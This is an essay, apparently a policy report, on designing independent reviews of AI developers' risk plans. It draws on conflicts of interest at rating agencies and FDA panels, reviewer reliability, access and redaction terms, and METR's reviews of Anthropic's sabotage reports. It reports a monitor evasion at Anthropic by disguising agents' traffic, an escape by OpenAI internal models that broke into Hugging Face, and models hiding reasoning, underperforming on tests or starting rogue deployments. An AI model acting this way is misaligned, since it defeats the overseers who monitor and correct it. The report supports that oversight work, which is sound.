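Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower (the "issuer") often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite work by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Both teams had the same employer, so a reviewer's exposure to the client seems to matter as well as who employs the reviewer.

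In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to payment up front. This presumably made it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a disappointing rating, but the issuer could still take its next deal to another agency.

The FDA's drug advisory committees are a closer parallel to an AI review panel. Their members are mostly scientific experts, who vote on questions about a company's drug. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 1,379 members and 15 years of votes. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties had an even chance of voting yes, a member tied only to the sponsor would have about a 60 per cent chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five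 times the odds, which would raise an even chance to 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with no ties.

These are correlations, and companies may simply appoint advisers who already like their products. Other studies have found weaker links. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and call the evidence on members' votes mixed. According to the Pink Sheet, the campaign group Public Citizen analysed 221 meetings and found only a weak relationship, and leaving out the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Swaying a few votes could easily overturn the verdict of a three-person panel, though it seldom overturns a large committee's majority.

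The evidence is firmer for people who speak at the committees' public hearings. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. An organiser should therefore ask witnesses as well as panel members about their financial ties, including those who represent the public. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts among its lay members than among its scientists.

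The drug evidence suggests that Larkfield would be safer choosing a reviewer who has advised four rival developers than one who has advised only Larkfield. A rule banning anyone with industry money would exclude both.

### The shortage of qualified people

A blanket ban would also exclude many experts. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reports that the FDA had trouble filling its committees after it tightened its conflict rules. According to the Searle Civil Justice Institute, commentators inside and outside the agency warned that strict rules could make its decisions worse. A panel with no ties to drug companies may be impartial but still miss a trial's flaws.

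This problem is worse in AI because much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the developers, which often pay their staff partly in shares. Brundage and colleagues accept that excluding every shareholder could leave too few auditors. They suggest that the lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, but that other team members may own shares if they disclose them. Someone who recently left the company could handle a narrow technical task under a lead auditor from elsewhere. The people designing the rules on independence also tend to come from the industry. Miles Brundage, for example, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded an institute to promote such audits, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported.

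In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. There are plenty of ordinary computer security auditors, but few know how to test a model's resistance to manipulation or the protection of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

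The shortage is worse than headcount suggests, because a review needs a mix of skills. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team alone. Brundage and colleagues would let them form consortia or hire specialists, provided that one lead auditor is responsible for the whole report.

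The shortage also weakens existing rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid reviewer can still depend on developers for access. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It needs that access to do the assessments, and developers grant it voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to soften a finding so that they can see the next model.

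Social ties can create the same pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo said that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating evaluators every few years might help, but Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings even with a three-year limit in place.

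### Pools, accreditation and assignment

Several proposals would stop developers from paying their reviewers directly. Brundage and colleagues list an industry-wide levy, a regulator-run pool, and payment by insurers or large business customers. They see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is probably weakest for the disasters that matter most here, because no insurer could pay for a pandemic and a policy would cap or exclude the loss. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

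They also propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several levels and specialist endorsements, and a body to audit the auditors. They model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body could inspect a sample of reviews and withdraw accreditation from anyone whose work was poor. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for easy terms.

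Some rules from financial auditing will be hard to apply to AI. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. A firm that only audited frontier developers would need at least eleven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 10 per cent, and only twelve developers have published safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also do other kinds of work.

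A workable scheme for Larkfield might have every developer pay a fixed levy into a pool. An independent body would keep a list of accredited teams, remove those with an exclusive tie to Larkfield, and draw one by lot from those with the right skills. It would pay that team a flat fee and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Even with only three or four teams in the draw, Larkfield could not reward the lenient ones with more work.

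Larkfield could still refuse to let the chosen team in. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to file an audit, yet about three in ten filed none in a given year, some of them claiming exemption. If no law enforces the scheme, an organiser can at best get Larkfield to promise in advance to accept whichever team is drawn, and announce any later refusal.

### How many reviewers

Even reviewers with no conflicts of interest often disagree. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of the 882 papers analysed. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35 per cent. One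 committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so a second panel might reject what the first unanimously approved.

The committees also flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so either committee alone would have missed nearly half of the 42 flagged papers.

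Reviewers of health research also disagree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 grant applications. They found no agreement between reviewers on the quality of the same application. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* gives one reason, which is that each reviewer consistently converted weaknesses into scores, but not in the same way as other reviewers. Larkfield's organiser could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand how serious a fault must be to change the verdict from "adequately supported" to "not adequately supported".

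More reviewers also help, and a standard formula shows how much. Suppose that each score is the true quality of the thing under review plus a personal error. Let r, the reliability of one reviewer, be the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The remaining share, 1 − r, comes from errors. Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves the first share alone but divides the second by k, because independent errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is therefore:

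r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if one reviewer's rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and the average of seven has 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. Doubling the panel to fourteen raises the figure only to 0.86.

A starting value of 0.3 is realistic and perhaps generous. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, cite reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 for single grant reviewers, so a panel would need 6 to 15 members to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals and found much lower reliability. Three reviewers together reached only 0.2, and it would have taken twelve to reach 0.5. But every proposal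 in that study eventually won funding, some after revision, so the proposals may not have differed much in quality.

Most safety reviews have fewer than seven people on any one question, so their overall grades are probably very noisy. The comparison with grants is loose, though, because reliability describes how well scores separate many proposals, and Larkfield has only one plan. Reviewers may also agree more about whether a filter was switched on than about whether a research idea is exciting.

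The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally reliable, that they are judging the same thing, and that their errors are independent. The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that real quality accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in scores, an error shared by all the reviewers for 20 per cent, and personal errors for the other 50. Comparing two reviewers' scores would then suggest that each has a reliability of 0.5, because the shared error adds to their agreement. For seven reviewers, the formula would give 0.88. But averaging shrinks only the personal errors, so real quality would account for just 53 per cent of the variation in the panel's average, and for only 60 per cent with a thousand reviewers.

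Choosing reviewers with more expertise doesn't reliably produce more agreement. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed about as often as pairs with less on which applications deserved money. Hesselberg and colleagues found slightly more disagreement among specialists, but specialists may disagree because they notice more, so this isn't a reason to prefer non-specialists. They also warn that very high agreement can mean that reviewers are too alike to catch each other's mistakes.

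When the aim is to find a flaw, having one reviewer who notices it matters more than having a good average across the group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each reviewer had an independent 40 per cent chance of spotting that Larkfield's staff checks depend on its filter. With five reviewers, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one spotted it. If all five were biologists who never thought to ask how an account reaches the staff, the chance would be zero, and adding five more like them would not help. Larkfield would do better with a biologist who has done the laboratory work, a specialist in designing trials, someone who breaks filters professionally and someone who has run a team that investigates misuse. If the budget allows, there should be two of each, working separately at first so that the organiser can see where people with the same knowledge disagree.

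## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and redactions

Even well-chosen reviewers can judge only what Larkfield shows them. Suppose that, three weeks into the review, the biologist asks for the sixty laboratory plans the novices wrote, and Larkfield's lawyers reply that the plans are confidential. The biologist can drop the request or complain about the refusal in the final report. If Larkfield controls publication, the complaint may never appear. It is better to settle what reviewers can see before the review starts, while they can still turn the job down.

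### What to put in writing

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out the terms that a developer and its outside evaluators should agree in advance. For Larkfield, the main ones might be these:

- Larkfield hands over the full risk report, the data from the trial, the records of the attacks on the filter and the log of flagged accounts.
- The reviewers can run the model themselves, with the filter on and off.
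- They can interview anyone who built the filter or checks accounts, with no manager in the room.
- They have eight weeks on site, and up to four more if a finding needs following up.
- Larkfield grants any further request unless it gives a specific reason for refusing, and the reviewers can publish the refusal.
- Larkfield has two weeks to point out factual errors in the draft and may remove only the kinds of secret that the agreement lists. The reviewers then publish on a fixed date.

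The reviewers need access to documents, systems and staff because each can reveal problems that the others miss. Larkfield's records might show that its staff examined every flagged account within a day. An interview might reveal that they rush through hundreds of accounts in the last hour of a shift, and a test with a planted account would show whether they catch it.

The time needed is hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They needed six days, partly because they had to ask how OpenAI had put its data together and request a fuller set of transcripts. Even then, according to Charnock and colleagues, they could not question the model involved or look directly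 at the infrastructure data.

The company needs protection too, and strict rules about what information reviewers can take off site can make it willing to show them more on site. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. METR (2026) tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

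The reviewers also need a promise that the company won't sue them for honest testing within the agreed limits. Both sides should settle what happens if a court demands the reviewers' notes. An American court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach, so a company may reasonably worry that a frank review will be used as evidence against it.

### Levels of access

Most outside testers have only sent prompts to a nearly finished model and read its answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do harm inside the developer long before release, the danger depends on the developer's procedures as well as on the model, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Reviewers with access to internal documents can examine the procedures on paper. "Embedded"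 evaluators go further and work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing one setting disguised the source of an agent's traffic, and the monitor then ignored that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer who had only the risk report and the finished model would almost certainly have missed it.

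Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Charnock and colleagues think AI is already changing fast enough to justify continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They point out that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

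There are not enough evaluators to do this everywhere. METR had six people at Anthropic in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Placing six people at each of the twelve developers with safety frameworks would take 72 people, more than METR's entire staff at the start of the year. Until the field grows, an organiser may have to choose whether to examine one safeguard in depth or all of them superficially. For Larkfield, I would choose to examine one in depth, since so much depends on the trial and the filter.

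### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic's Dario Amodei in promising outside evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors.

The assignments are narrower than the promise suggested. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

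Critics objected within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Larkfield, the engineer who knows that the filter was off last Tuesday may not be on the list, and is unlikely to come forward if the company has to be involved.

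OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. People may be reassured to hear that assessors spent four months inside OpenAI and found nothing alarming, even though the assessors could not have found much.

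Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, the public might never have learned of the restrictions. Every reviewer should insist on the same right, since granting it does an honest developer very little harm.

A broader objection is that the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A fixed-term contract would help somewhat, since the company would have to break it openly to leave early, but the company could still decline to renew it.

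### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has published unusually detailed terms for reviews of its risk reports. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, a review is compulsory when a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. This means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research.
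- It is "significantly redacted", so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second is met. The trust can also request a review when neither condition applies, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) gave the trust both powers in April. Without them, the company's managers would largely decide when outsiders could check their work.

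Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also cannot have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there.

External reviewers receive the report within a week after Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust do. Anthropic removes only what the law requires it to remove or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then, so the review doesn't delay that decision, though it may influence the next one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

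Thirty days is also a tight target. METR's lightweight review of one section of the August report came out on 20 October, at least seven weeks after the report.

The review has to cover four topics:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- where the reviewer disagrees with its main claims, and why
- what would reduce the risks further.

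The reviewer must also describe the general nature and extent of the redactions without revealing what they conceal. The reviewer must then say whether they accept Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

The last question doesn't require reviewers to say when they agree with Anthropic because of hidden evidence, although readers would be relying on that evidence just as heavily. A better question would be whether any of the reviewer's conclusions depend on it.

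Other developers make less specific commitments. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's framework, which provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". Both passages are about testing models, so a company could honour them without letting anyone review its argument. Meta took part in METR's pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026, but that doesn't commit it to taking part in another. An Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only to check that they comply with the law.

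### What METR was allowed to publish

METR's two largest assessments of 2026 show how terms on access, confidentiality and redactions work in practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

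Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also answered detailed questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could release. METR wrote the public report itself and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but did not need their approval to publish it. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

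METR says it made concessions to get this access. Any company could withdraw without any public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

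METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no sign that it hid a serious danger. But letting companies withdraw silently could badly distort the public record. Suppose ten companies agreed to reviews and the four with the worst results withdrew. The public would see six fairly good reports and might conclude that the industry was in good shape. If the agreement required METR to announce every review when it began, readers would at least know that four were missing.

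The assessment at Anthropic published on 5 November went deeper. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. As usual, it took no payment.

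Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but it could not veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, in line with an approach METR had published in October.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Readers can see some of the evidence. For example, scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Most of the key evidence is hidden, but METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard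 to even describe without revealing secrets.

METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might well have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the evidence. If the evidence were clear, one honest reader could report what it showed.

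### Reasons for redaction

Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting a risk report, though it allows others. Anthropic said its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, because faster competitors might build dangerous models sooner, or simply a commercial one. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

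The fear of leaks is reasonable. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses.

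Secrecy can also mislead readers, even when the difference between the public and private versions of a document seems small. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In public, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made a very close and uncertain judgement sound settled, when a doubling in the pace of progress could make external review compulsory.

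A reviewer can often protect a secret while publishing the fact that readers need. Two of the 100 attacks on Larkfield's filter succeeded. Printing their wording would help future attackers, so Larkfield should remove it. Readers can learn a lot from the number of successes and attackers very little, so it should stay. If Larkfield wants to hide the number because a competitor's filter did better, the reviewers should refuse. Amodei has proposed a similar rule, under which a company could redact sensitive material but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. But he would also allow companies to redact commercially sensitive information, which could include almost any bad finding about a product.

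### Checking what the public can't see

There are several ways to make redactions easier to trust, and each leaves readers relying on somebody's word.

| Remedy | What readers learn | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company marks each redaction and gives a reason | Where something is missing | Whether it matters |
| The reviewer states whether the conclusions depend on redacted material | Whether it matters | The reviewer's judgement |
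| The reviewer publishes a table of withheld evidence | What kind of evidence is missing | What the evidence showed |
| A second cleared reader examines the full evidence | Whether another expert agrees | The honesty and independence of both readers |

Marking redactions takes little effort, and Anthropic promises to mark every one in its public risk reports. But with marking alone, readers can't tell whether a black bar covers a password or the result of the most important test. A reviewer's statement about the redactions solves this problem as long as the reviewer has a low threshold for raising concerns. METR's threshold in the four-company assessment was high, so readers could infer less from its silence about a redaction than they might have assumed.

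A table of withheld evidence is more useful when the redactions matter. If Larkfield's reviewers relied on a withheld staff survey and a withheld laboratory trial, a table listing both would let a critic point out that such surveys tend to be unreliable, though the critic still couldn't check the trial.

For that, a second expert has to read the evidence. Anthropic already shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns if the public version is misleading. This is a real safeguard, but those employees work for the company. An outsider from a different organisation would be better, preferably one who reaches a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so METR need not be the only outside reader. But each extra reader could leak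 the evidence, so Larkfield's organiser might ask for a second one only when the plan's main conclusion rests on hidden evidence.

None of these remedies covers evidence that the company never put in the report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, there were no specific redactions to assess. Yet the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Larkfield could likewise publish a report with no redactions by summarising its trial in one sentence and withholding the data. The agreement should therefore require Larkfield to give the reviewers a list of all the evidence it considered, including anything it left out of the report, and apply the same tests to omissions as to redactions.

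## Checking the plan's argument claim by claim

Larkfield's reviewers now have the evidence. It is more useful for them to judge each claim in the risk report separately than to say whether they believe the report as a whole. If they judged only the whole report, two of them might reject it for unrelated reasons, and Larkfield wouldn't know what to fix. The fullest published example of claim-by-claim review is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports, which produced five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

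Those reviews cover only one developer, which volunteered for them. Anthropic (2025) released the first of the reports as practice for rules it might adopt later. METR has also assessed Google, Meta and OpenAI, but in those cases it wrote its own account of the risk instead of judging arguments the companies had published. The reviews therefore show how the method works when a company answers questions, but they offer little evidence of what happens when a company stalls.

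### From a list of claims to a verdict

Other reviewers could copy the method in five steps:

1. List the claims, including any that the company relies on without stating them.
2. Mark the load-bearing claims, the ones whose failure would overturn the conclusion.
3. For each claim, judge the evidence and the reasoning separately.
4. Grade each problem by whether it would change the conclusion.
5. Say whether you agree with each claim, and then with the conclusion.

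Listing the claims takes some care, because one sentence can contain two. When Larkfield says its model lacks the dangerous ability, it is making a claim about the trial, where novices did no better with the model than with a search engine, and another about what would happen with a real attacker. The trial data could establish the first claim, but the second needs an argument.

Unstated claims are harder to spot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's list of load-bearing claims should have included the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude models on a large scale, where they might have more chances to do damage. Anthropic's 2025 report had included that claim. If it were false, the case that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other companies would be much weaker.

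Reviewers can find the claims that the plan's conclusion depends on by supposing that each claim is false in turn. If Larkfield's filter stopped nothing, the risk would still be low as long as the model couldn't help a novice. If the model could help a novice, the risk would be far above Larkfield's limit even with the filter working as it did in testing. For now, the conclusion depends on the claim that the model can't help a novice, and not on the claim about the filter.

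METR judges "adequacy of information", which is whether the company presents its evidence clearly and has left out anything it could easily supply. It separately judges "analytical rigor", which is whether the evidence supports the claim. Anthropic once cited its model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR accepted that the model was vulnerable but thought this was barely evidence about its ability to carry out complex plans, so publishing more data on jailbreaks would not have helped.

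Larkfield's trial has the same kind of problem. Suppose 10 per cent of novices could plan the work with a search engine and 30 per cent with the model. With thirty people in each group, the trial would have at best an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Larkfield may have reported every result honestly and still drawn a conclusion the trial was too small to support.

METR grades a problem as minor if it is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant problem creates real doubt about a claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and a critical one is likely to change the conclusion. Larkfield's reviewers might end up with these invented grades:

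| Claim | Load-bearing? | Evidence | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in the trial did no better with the model | Yes | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model would not help a real attacker | Yes | Sufficient | Critical issue | Uncertain |
| The filter stops about 98 per cent of attempts | No | Sufficient | Significant issue | Mostly agree |
| Staff would notice misuse that the filter misses | No | Sufficient | Significant issue | Disagree |

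The reviewers reject the last claim, but it matters less than the second, which they are unsure about. Averaging the grades or counting the problems would hide this difference in importance.

### The October 2025 pilot

In the first report, Anthropic considered whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage something on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low but not negligible" and described nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or copying itself out of the company. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

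METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) breaks the report's argument into sixteen claims. METR agreed with fourteen and mostly agreed with the other two, which concern hidden reasoning and lasting goals. The review took about ten weeks, during which Anthropic kept revising the report.

Early on, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that METR expected its own verdict to depend on. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included these:

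- Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test at any stage of training.
- METR could see the model's actual written reasoning and not a tidied summary.
- Anthropic was not withholding anything that its researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities.

METR had used a similar list with OpenAI for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in its test results. A checklist covers things that an outsider could hardly discover by testing the model, and it puts the company on record. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read its answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The public can't check the answers this way because they are still secret.

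METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very weak check. If one in five relevant employees knew of a mistake, interviewing one at random would miss it 80 per cent of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11 per cent.

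Follow-up questions worked better. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway. METR therefore asked Anthropic how much of this pressure it had put on the written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

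This correction affected the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning, which supported much of the rest of the argument. METR still had a significant objection to that part of the argument in the final version. METR thought the model could be pursuing bad goals almost by instinct, without needing to write about them. It considered this unlikely, and thought the model's limited abilities kept the risk low anyway.

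A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have recorded a false assurance, though nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead. Larkfield might also say, sincerely but wrongly, that its filter was on for every account, so the reviewers should ask who checked and how, and then ask for the logs.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original ones. The review clearly improved the report. But METR published only the totals for the earlier draft, so readers can't see which mistakes Anthropic fixed after METR caught them.

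A company's first draft is the best evidence of how carefully it reasons when no outsider is checking. The six significant issues in Anthropic's draft are therefore a better guide than the three in the final version to how likely an unreviewed plan is to have a serious flaw. Even six may be an underestimate, since Anthropic knew that METR would read the draft.

### Reviewing both versions

METR changed its practice for the next report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026 it published one review of the original text, which it had received from Anthropic on 11 February, and another of the revised text of 3 March. An appendix to the second review lists the two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped because of the revisions. METR advised readers to use the first review.

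In the March review, METR asked about more than two dozen points and labelled some objections as "resolved by private correspondence". Readers can see that METR had an objection and dropped it, but they often can't see why.

Anthropic's published report included a test of how well the model could carry out a harmful side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, Anthropic later said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. Similarly, if Larkfield's reviewers find an error in the filter tests, they should trust the trial a little less as well, even if the error made the filter look worse than it was.

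METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from its testers. It still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because other claims supported it and partly because the model's weeks in public use had been uneventful.

### A right conclusion from a weak argument

The gap between argument and conclusion was wider in METR's next review, published in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating scientific research. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields and said the model couldn't yet replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic, none of them thought the model met the threshold.

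METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was that a replacement within three months was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1 in 1,000.
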